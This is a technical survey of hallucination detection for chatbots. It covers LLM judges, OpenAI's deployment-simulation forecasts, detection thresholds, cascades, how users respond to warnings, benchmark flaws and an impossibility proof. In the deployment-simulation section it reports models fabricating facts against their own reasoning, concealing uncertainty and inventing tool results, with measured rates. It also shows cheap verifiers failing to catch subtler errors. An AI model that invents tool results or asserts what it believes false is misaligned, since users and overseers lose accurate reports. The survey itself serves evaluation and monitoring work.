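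Dividing a judge's reported rate by its recall doesn't help when the judge flags nothing, because the result is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for live chatbots that carry out transactions. The judge reported a rate of 0% on one batch, although its recall was only about 0.2. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

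The same paper shows why the units must match. Its recall of 0.2 means that the judge detected 20% of the failure patterns, not 20% of the faulty turns. If the judge misses a pattern that causes most of the faulty turns, it may catch far fewer than one in five of those turns.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An operator can measure a rate in live traffic only after releasing the model. OpenAI tries to estimate it beforehand with deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

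1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next turn.
3. Search these turns for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a fixed set of judges to count each known kind per 100,000 turns.
5. After the release, run the same judges on real traffic and compare the rates.

The error factor is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the forecast is 200 and the actual rate is 300, or the other way round, the error factor is 1.5.

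Three of their 20 categories are close to hallucination. "Fabricated facts" covers only information that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, so it leaves out most honest mistakes. "Conceals uncertainty" means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete, and "lying about tools" includes inventing results from a search or another tool. These are the rates per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4:

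| Category | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |

The simulation correctly predicted that invented tool results would become three times as common. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. For the first two categories, assuming no change would have been more accurate.

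More generally, the simulation came closer than the previous model's rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and a test the researchers had planned in advance didn't show that it was better overall. But where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in eight of 11 categories. Among disallowed kinds of content with changes that large, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times out of 13, compared with seven for OpenAI's tests on hard cases. Those categories include hate and harassment but not hallucination, so they offer only indirect evidence about factual errors.

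For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a median error factor of 1.5 across the group of categories that includes fabricated facts. The company calculated this by having GPT-5.5 replay its own earlier conversations and comparing the rates with those in the original turns. An error of that size would make a real rate of 300 per 100,000 appear as 200 or 450, and half the categories had errors at least as large. The figure also leaves out any change in what users ask after a release. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

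OpenAI also acknowledged that its judge for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, which is hard to avoid when fabrications are this rare. If a judge flags 322 turns per 100,000 and wrongly flags 0.2% of the turns without fabricated facts, about 200 of those 322 flags are false alarms.

Other companies could replay their own stored conversations before changing models. Researchers without access to private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. With either source, the new model writes only one turn per conversation, so the simulation can't show how an early mistake affects later turns.

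### Comparing models and months

If a judge has the same error rates on two models and is better than chance, the model with the higher flagged rate also has the higher true rate, apart from sampling noise. The size of the difference can still be wrong. If OpenAI's judge caught 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flagged 3% of correct ones, the corrected rates would be 12.6% for o3 and 1.9% for gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of 85% instead of the published 65%.

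If the judge's error rates differ between the models, even the ranking can be wrong. A judge might flag 12% of turns from each of two models but have a specificity of 0.95 on the first and 0.90 on the second, perhaps because the second cites unfamiliar sources. If its sensitivity were 0.80 on both, the true hallucination rates would be 9.3% and 2.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on each.

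OpenAI encountered this problem with GPT-5.5. Its tests suggested that the model fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 did, but the company suspected that it had caused false alarms by removing personal details from the conversations, and that these affected the two models differently.

Rates from different reports are even harder to compare. In OpenAI's December 2025 test of GPT-5 Thinking, 1.1% of claims were wrong and 7.3% of answers contained a major error, according to the news site AIgazine. In August, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for a model of the same name. If AIgazine's figures are right, the rate of wrong claims fell to about a quarter of what it was, while the rate of answers with a major error rose. A change in the prompts, the judge or the model's version could explain this better than a real trend.

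A published figure can also change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that Astra's hallucination rate on an internal benchmark was 4.2% when OpenAI first published its announcement on 3 September, 2% later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next evening. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back, so Astra's advantage grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold and then shrank again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", which is about as large as Astra's rate. Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

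OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. That matches the gap between 4.2% and 12.2%, so the benchmark probably doesn't measure factual errors in general.

Comparing hallucination rates from different months raises similar problems, even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more while one model was deployed than between successive models, but OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. Users may ask different questions in December than in June, and a vendor may update the judge without notice.

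An operator can separate these causes by keeping a fixed set of old turns and having the judge regrade them each month. If the number of flags on that set changes by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. If it stays the same while the rate in new traffic rises, the operator can replay last month's conversations with the current chatbot. If the replayed conversations have a higher rate than before, the chatbot or its documents have probably changed, but if the rate is the same, users are probably asking harder questions.

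## Thresholds, rare errors and delay in live use

To turn a detector's score into a live flag, an operator has to choose a threshold and decide when the check should run.

### Why flags get worse when errors are rare

Let π be the share of items that are bad, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share Rπ of all items and wrongly flags a share F(1 − π), so

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

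The best probe from Obeso and colleagues had about 70% recall on long answers at a 10% false positive rate. The table applies those figures to 10,000 entities.

| Share of entities that are bad | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,400 | 800 | 64% |
| 1 in 20 | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 990 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, and its AUC could be the same. In the last row, perfect recall would raise precision only from 7% to 9%, while a false positive rate of 1% would raise it to 41%. For a given detector, though, lowering the false positive rate also lowers recall.

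The formula also applies to whole conversations. Burdisso and colleagues' streaming detectors wrongly flagged 12–16% of correct conversations, so if one conversation in 20 went wrong, only about one in four flagged conversations would actually have gone wrong.

### From entities to turns

If a turn contains 20 correct entities, each with an independent 10% risk of a false flag, the chance that it gets no flags is 0.9^20, or 12%. So 88% of such turns get at least one false flag.

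Showing a warning on every turn that contains a flag would then be nearly useless. A turn with one hallucinated entity and 19 correct ones gets at least one flag 96% of the time. But if one turn in five has such an error and the rest are correct, only 21% of the flagged turns contain a hallucination, compared with 20% of all turns.

False flags probably aren't independent, since a probe may react to an unfamiliar subject and flag many entities in the same turn. Suppose the risk of a false flag is 34% per entity in a quarter of turns and 2% in the rest. The average risk is still 10%, but only about half of correct turns get at least one false flag. If false flags occurred only in turns where all 20 entities were flagged, just 10% of correct turns would be affected. The average is two false flags per turn in every case.

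If flags were independent, the false positive rate per entity would have to be about 0.5% to keep 90% of correct turns free of false flags. Operators rarely know how strongly flags cluster, so measuring the false positive rate on whole turns is safer.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a detector estimates that a turn has a probability p of being wrong. Let C_false be the cost of flagging a correct turn, and C_miss the extra cost of missing a wrong turn instead of catching it. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

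p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A shop's chatbot might pass flagged turns to an employee. If a needless check costs $4 and a missed error costs $16 in returns and complaints, the shop should flag turns whose probability of error is at least 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. A medical service might pay a nurse $10 for each needless check and estimate the average harm from a missed error at $1,990. Its threshold is 10/(10 + 1,990), or 0.5%, so it should accept up to 199 false alarms to catch one error. This assumes the nurse still checks each turn carefully after many false alarms.

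The best threshold also depends on what the flag triggers. If the chatbot replaces a flagged turn with "I don't know", a false flag deprives the user of a correct answer. If it rewrites the turn, it may remove a correct claim. A mistaken visible mark does less harm, but marks prevent harm only if the user acts on them. If a needless mark costs the shop $0.50 and marks prevent half of the harm from wrong answers, the shop should leave turns alone below a risk of about 6%, mark them between 6% and 30%, and pass them to an employee above 30%.

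This rule works only if p is calibrated, so that an estimated risk of 20% is a real risk of 20%. The detector in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) had an expected calibration error of 0.142 before correction, so its estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average. With errors that large, the medical service couldn't use a threshold of 0.5%.

To calibrate a detector, an operator can group labelled turns by score and use the share of wrong turns in each group as the probability of error. This takes many labels when errors are rare, because 1,000 turns with a true risk of 0.5% contain only about five errors.

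A detector calibrated on a test set can also give badly wrong probabilities in live use. In a test set where half the turns are wrong, a score of 80% means four wrong turns for every correct one. If only 5% of live turns are wrong, correct turns are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the same score means four wrong turns for every 19 correct ones, or a 17% chance that the turn is wrong. That turn shouldn't go to the shop's employee, even though 80% is far above the threshold. This correction assumes that wrong turns in the test set resemble wrong turns in live traffic, and that correct turns in the two also resemble each other.

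Commercial scores aren't necessarily probabilities. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check that scores how well an answer follows from a source. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check can block every answer that scores below a threshold set by the operator. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversations on the newer version. The older version gives lower scores for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so AWS advises customers who switch versions to retest their thresholds on their own data. On its news blog, AWS says that a finance chatbot may need a high threshold because its customers are less tolerant of inaccurate content.

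### When to run the check

The timing determines which detectors are fast enough and what the user sees.

| When the check runs | Detectors that fit | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers | Sufficiency checks, probes that read the question | A normal answer, a refusal or a request for details |
| While the model writes | Token probabilities, probes | Text that may stop or change partway through |
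| After the turn is complete but before delivery | Entailment models, token classifiers, LLM judges, repeated answers | A wait, then the checked turn |
| After delivery | Web searches, claim-by-claim checks, people | The turn, sometimes followed by a correction |

Some checks can run before the model answers. *HALT* (2026) describes a detector that predicts the risk of hallucination from the model's internal activity on the question. It adds less than a thousandth of the computation needed to write one token. HaluGate's question classifier takes about 12 milliseconds, according to vLLM. Writer, which sells AI software to companies, notes that an early check can save time, because the model never runs if the check blocks the request. A system can also run the check and the model in parallel and hold the answer until the check finishes. Early checks are best suited to knowledge gaps, since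 they can't detect mistakes the model makes later, while writing the answer.

In the *PoP* tests, the risk score passed its threshold while the model was still writing, an average of 1.2 tokens after an error began. In one example, the score rose sharply near the last word of "The capital of France is Zurich." For hallucinated entities, precision was 72% and recall was 68%.

Waiting for more tokens gives the detector more evidence but lets the user read more of the false claim. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay, and adapts a method called CUSUM that engineers use to spot faults in factories. In its standard form, CUSUM keeps a running total

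W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ℓ_t)

where ℓ_t is positive if the detector's reading at token t is more typical of hallucinated text and negative if it is more typical of correct text. The alarm goes off when W_t passes a threshold. If each hallucinated token adds 1 on average, a threshold of 5 means a delay of about five tokens, and a threshold of 8 means about eight but fewer false alarms. The chatbot can hide such a delay by displaying its text slightly late. At 50 tokens per second, staying ten tokens behind costs only 0.2 seconds.

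Very fast detectors can be weak. In *PARALLAX*, only one detector that took under 10 milliseconds beat guessing on questions about common misconceptions. It took 2 milliseconds and had an AUC of 0.62. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUC of 0.75 but took 111 milliseconds.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways for operators to check text during delivery. By default, the system scans each piece of text before sending it. In the other mode, it sends each piece immediately and blocks later pieces if it finds a problem. This adds no delay, but users can read the start of a bad answer before the system blocks the rest.

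A detector can also influence which token the model picks. *LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) tested a simple rule that penalises any number that doesn't appear in the source. In three models, the rule cut unsupported numbers written as digits by 65–86% and added only 5–9% to the running time. But it also suppresses correct calculations. If the source reports that revenue rose from 2,400 million to 3,100 million, the model can't easily write that it grew by 29%.

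Beccard also tried a neural detector that covers other kinds of claims. The detector reduced hallucinated passages by 27% in one model but increased running time by 742%. It had no clear effect on the other two models.

If a turn is checked before delivery, waiting for the model to finish writing can delay the user more than the check itself. HaluGate's full check adds a fraction of a second and an LLM judge adds a few seconds, while a typical answer takes 5–30 seconds to write, according to vLLM. If the model takes ten seconds to write an answer, a user who could have started reading almost immediately waits ten seconds for the first word.

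A check that runs after the reply is delivered has time for web searches or a human reviewer. How well the correction works may depend on who makes it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a user study of social chatbots, found that a correction by the chatbot itself was the only approach that fixed the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Even then, some participants didn't regain all of their earlier trust.

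### Cascades

A cascade uses a cheap test to decide which turns get an expensive one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns are wrong. The cheap test has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the expensive test has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows:

| | Wrong turns | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|
| All turns | 50 | 950 |
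| Sent to the expensive test | 45 | 285 |
| Flagged by both tests | 36 | 14 |

The cascade's recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and its precision is also about 72%. The expensive test alone would catch 40 wrong turns, but its precision would be only 46%, and it would have to check all 1,000 turns instead of 330. The cascade's recall could be as high as 80% if both tests tend to miss the same errors, or as low as 70% if they miss different ones.

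The average delay can be misleading. An average of about one second could mean that two thirds of users wait 12 milliseconds for a fast test and the rest wait three seconds for a slower one.

The cascade in *The Alignment Tax* (2026) runs a low-compute test first, accepts its flags, and sends only the remaining items to the next test. This raises recall, because an error goes undetected only if every test misses it. Two independent tests with a recall of 60% each would catch 84% of errors. But if each had a false positive rate of 10%, the combined rate would be 19%.

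*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a low-compute text score that sent only 10% of items in a summarisation benchmark to a more compute-intensive detector and kept most of that detector's accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and compute worsened quickly when it sent more, and the score was weak on reasoning errors. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) calls a second model only for some answers. More calls always helped if the second model was stronger than the chatbot's, but an intermediate number worked best if it was weaker.

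A cascade can also have a cheap model answer first and a strong model write a new answer if a verifier rejects the first one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems. The cheap model got 39% of them wrong. GPT-4o mini, as the verifier, accepted 42% of the wrong answers, which implies about 16 undetected errors per 100 questions. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of them, or about two per 100 questions, but sent 46% of all questions to the strong model.

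Rajput and colleagues attribute that high share to excessive rejection. But by their figures, about 37 of the 46 answers rejected per 100 questions were wrong, so most of the cost came from the cheap model's errors.

A better cheap model can make wrong answers harder for the verifier to catch. On easier problems, GPT-4o mini, acting as the verifier, accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of a much larger model's, probably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. In another test, the researchers repeatedly retrained the cheap model on the answers that the verifier had rejected. Judged by the verifier, about 3% of delivered answers were wrong throughout, but the true share ranged from 14% to 32%.

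### How users respond to marked text

Good marks can help people read an answer critically. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people chatbot answers, some with deliberate errors, about fictional company documents. Participants had five minutes per answer to complete a short quiz on the facts and could open the documents.

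| Marks in the answer | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and explanations | 86.9% |

Participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful, although explanations didn't improve their accuracy. They also seemed to open the documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 without them.

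The detector in this study was unusually accurate, marking all 104 sentences with inserted errors and only 19 of the 501 others, a false positive rate of about 4%. When Kamei and colleagues deliberately put wrong marks on half of another set of answers, quiz accuracy was 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so the wrong marks may not explain the whole difference, but they may cancel most of the benefit of marking.

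Marks based on token probabilities did less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then answer again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On the logic questions, red and pink highlights on improbable words made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often. A fixed reminder to verify the answer worked better on these questions, but neither method improved people's use of advice about the jar.

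Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found that a general warning had no detectable effect in their trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They showed 186 medical students a diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, that disagreed with the students' own. Students changed their answer in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They rarely followed the advice even without the warning, which left little room for it to make them more cautious. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

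Confidence labels can change how accurate people think an answer is, even when the label is wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. Participants rated answers with a high-confidence label 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers with a low-confidence label 3.62. The difference in ratings between correct and wrong answers was almost exactly the same size, so a misplaced label could cancel out people's own ability to tell them apart.

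After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer affected their trust. Average trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence label, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. In separate interviews, Warren and colleagues found that some people read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was right.

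Even calibrated confidence scores may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which of the answers with the same score were right.

Highlighting the supporting evidence can make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether answers with or without highlighted facts were correct. Highlights cut their checking time by nearly 25% and raised their accuracy on correct answers from 79% to 84%, but they recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, fewer than without highlights. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, links to sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. The difference may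 be that links encourage users to check the answer themselves, whereas highlights can make it look as if the system has already checked it.

People can also tire of seeing likely errors marked. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), participants corrected speech transcripts with likely errors highlighted, and the highlights didn't clearly help them fix more errors. Of the 16 who commented on the highlights, 10 found them irritating and 7 said they had started to ignore them.

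*SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume the system has verified any text it didn't highlight. In a turn with 20 correct entities and one false one, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would mark two correct entities on average and miss the false one 30% of the time.

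## Whether high test scores mean a detector works

Researchers and vendors usually support a detector with a high score on a public benchmark. An operator who expects reliable flags in a live chatbot because of that score is relying on four premises:

1. The benchmark's labels are right.
2. The test contains no shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the labels but has nothing to do with why an answer is wrong.
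3. The score carries over to new data, such as the operator's own conversations.
4. A single detector can recognise hallucinations in general, whatever the subject.

### Labels based on shared words

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies label them automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the series has m words, the answer a words and the reference r words, then

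ROUGE-L = 2m/(a + r)

Studies often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the chatbot replies "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 2/7, or 0.29, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "within 30 days" and the chatbot says "within 90 days", the score is 4/6, or 0.67, and a false answer passes.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries. They found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those an LLM judge flagged. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

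They then used the judge's labels to rescore six detectors on three question sets. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on the Google queries, where the AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 and perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the new score; relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from an average of 0.78 to 0.71. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of three of the six detectors rose.

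Bad labels can therefore change a score in either direction. Let a be the share of items labelled bad that really are bad, and b the share of items labelled good that are in fact bad. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUC of only 0.90. Mistakes of this kind lower the score of any detector that is better than guessing, although mistakes that depend on something the detector also responds to can raise it.

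Length is one such feature. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were correct, and some detectors also give longer answers higher risk scores. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information but raised the AUC under ROUGE-L labels from 0.85 to 0.96 on the Google queries.

Length remained useful under the judge's labels because wrong answers did tend to be longer. With Mistral, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for perplexity. Length would not help a detector if the chatbot wrote every answer to a fixed length.

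The judge's labels aren't a perfect standard either, as the paper acknowledges. They count refusals as hallucinations, so correctly giving an honest "I don't know" a low risk score would lower a detector's test score. Using web search doesn't eliminate labeling errors, since Obeso and colleagues' annotation process missed about a fifth of the errors they had planted.

### Shortcuts in the test data

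Even when a test set's labels are correct, a detector can score well by predicting them from something irrelevant. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such shortcuts in six test sets. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other open models. In four of the sets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector could learn how the wording of the two differs without learning anything about how models hallucinate.

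To measure this, the researchers built a control that compares the wording of hallucinated and reference answers and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model's internal activity. Its AUC was 0.98 on the question-answering set HaluEval, so a similar score there is very little evidence that a detector works. Wording was a weaker clue in the other three sets, where the control scored 0.69–0.89.

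The paper's own probe, DRIFT, tracks how the model's hidden state changes between layers:

1. It takes the hidden states at four depths, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model, and averages each over the answer's tokens.
2. For each of the six pairs of layers, it subtracts one average from the other and adds two numbers that describe how far apart they are.
3. A linear classifier turns the resulting list, 49,164 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, into a probability of hallucination.

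DRIFT had an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question, the AUC fell to 0.62.

Two of the six sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain answers that models wrote freely. The table shows the AUCs of selected methods.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not given |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
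| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and DRIFT still performed well, while most other methods did little better than guessing. These two are probes trained on labelled examples, and each averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models. DRIFT's subtraction step seems unnecessary, because a version that placed the hidden states side by side instead did just as well.

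The paper's numbers don't fully support its conclusions. The wording control reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording could account for part of the two probes' 0.91. According to the paper, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main results list one at 0.78. The main results also list an AUC of 0.55 for DRIFT on a medical test set, while a later check lists 0.89.

Both probes failed on RAGTruth, which is surprising because the probe that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on it did fairly well. Sample size may explain the difference. *PARALLAX* used only 500 RAGTruth answers and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 for training.

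A detector can take a shortcut on RAGTruth too, by recognising the type of task. The dataset mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule flagging every business description and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70, and ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on the supplied text and how much on its training, scored 0.73–0.75.

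Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions. The researchers found that a linear probe on the hidden states could detect with perfect accuracy whether a prompt contained structured data, so a detector could easily learn to recognise the task instead of the errors. They don't blame RAGTruth for this, because it reported results for each task separately.

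The same thing could happen in a support chatbot. Suppose 40 of 100 refund turns and 5 of 100 baggage turns are wrong. A detector that flags every refund turn and no baggage turns has a recall of 89%, a false positive rate of 39% and an AUC of 0.75. The operator could learn from it that refund answers need work, but not which ones to correct.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All the detectors used the internal activity of Llama 2 7B.

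| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The task shortcut inflates the scores in the RAGTruth column. Within single tasks, the linear probe scored 0.64–0.69, so its score drops less on new data than the table suggests. Even so, it could barely detect hallucinations on SQuAD.

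Researchers tune ReDeEP's settings on labelled data, though it doesn't learn from labels the way a probe does. With Llama 3 8B, its AUC on a dataset called Dolly was 0.62 after tuning on Dolly, and 0.50 with the settings that worked best on RAGTruth.

A detector can even tend to give correct answers higher risk scores than incorrect ones. In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT did this on HaluBench after training on the medical set, with an AUC of 0.33. Cherif found the same reversal on small models in semantic entropy, an LLM judge and one other detector. An operator who adopted such a detector without labelled conversations to test it on would mostly warn users about correct answers.

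These failures seem to conflict with the results from Obeso and colleagues, whose entity probes lost less than 0.05 in AUC when they moved from long answers to short ones. The difference may be that entity probes have a narrower target, since they only need to detect one fairly specific event, a model guessing a name, date or number. A label for a whole answer covers invented details, misread passages and contradictions, which may leave different traces in the hidden states. A probe trained on one mixture of these errors could therefore fail on another.

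Dubanowska and colleagues write that detectors might do clearly better than chance with a narrower definition of hallucination. They recommend that researchers study specific kinds of hallucination, such as errors about entities the model lacks information about.

But the two studies also differ in other ways. Obeso and colleagues used newer models and far more varied training prompts, and they left borderline cases out of their short-answer test. An experiment could separate these explanations by labelling the same answers both ways, training one probe on each set of labels, and testing both probes on the same new dataset.

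A detector's performance can vary between tasks even when researchers retrain it for each one. OpenHalDet, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Detectors that need training are trained and tested on separate answers from the same dataset, so the benchmark doesn't test them on unfamiliar data. The table gives the AUCs of four detectors with Llama 3.1 8B. MIND is a small neural network that reads hidden states.

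| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

An operator who chose Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for its score of 0.93 on tool use would get much less reliable warnings about summaries. Scores also depend on the chatbot's model. On tool use, perplexity had an AUC of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.66 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

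Papers can also train the same detector in different ways. MIND scored between 0.48 and 0.67 in *PARALLAX*, far below its best results in OpenHalDet. The original method creates training labels automatically, and *PARALLAX* used a version of that approach. OpenHalDet instead trained MIND on answers that a language model had labelled as correct or hallucinated. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the test data also differed.

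OpenHalDet may also have reversed any detector scores that pointed the wrong way. None of the AUCs in its main results is below 0.50, even though several detectors are so close to guessing that chance alone should have put some below it. A live system can reverse scores like this only if it has labelled examples.

### Whether a general detector can exist

These failures might only mean that researchers haven't found the right method yet. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a general detector is possible even with unlimited data and computing power.

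In this framework, a possible world is a set of true statements. The real world, K, is on a known list of possible worlds, and the list may be infinite. G is the set of all statements the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

The detector isn't told which possible world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement belongs to a given possible world and whether the model can produce that statement. After each true statement it receives, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, every verdict is correct.

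Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner with the same examples could work out which world is real. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose a learner can identify K. It can then go through all possible statements in order and look for one that is in G but not in K. If the model hallucinates, such a statement will turn up.
- Suppose instead that a detector exists. The learner can give it each possible world in turn, as if that world were a language model's output. A world that lacks some true statement drops out once that statement appears among the examples. A world that contains all the true statements and some false ones drops out once the detector reports that it hallucinates. The first world left on the list is K.

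It is often impossible to work out what the world is like from true statements alone. Suppose an airline's chatbot says that customers can request a refund at any time. The airline may have no time limit, or it may accept requests only up to some unknown number of days after purchase. A detector that sees only accepted requests can't tell whether the chatbot is right.

At first, all the requests are from day 1. The limit could be one day, so the detector must eventually flag the chatbot as hallucinating. Then requests from day 2 appear until the detector flags it again, followed by requests from day 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the airline has no limit and the chatbot was right, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times. If the detector stopped flagging it at some point, the detector would fail if the limit were the latest day in the requests so far.

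The paper's own illustration, in which each world contains the multiples of one whole number, doesn't show this, because a learner can solve it by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples. The theorem doesn't depend on that illustration, and the difficulty also arises outside contrived cases. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that fairly simple rules can describe.

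Labelled errors change the result. For example, a single refused request from day 31 would prove the airline's chatbot wrong. Karbasi and colleagues show that if every possible statement eventually appears labelled true or false, a detector can succeed for any list of worlds by reporting a hallucination once the model can produce a statement labelled false.

This rule only looks up statements it has already seen, and it may have to wait indefinitely. The proof therefore doesn't show that a practical number of labelled errors would be enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave that question open, along with whether detection still works if some labels are wrong.

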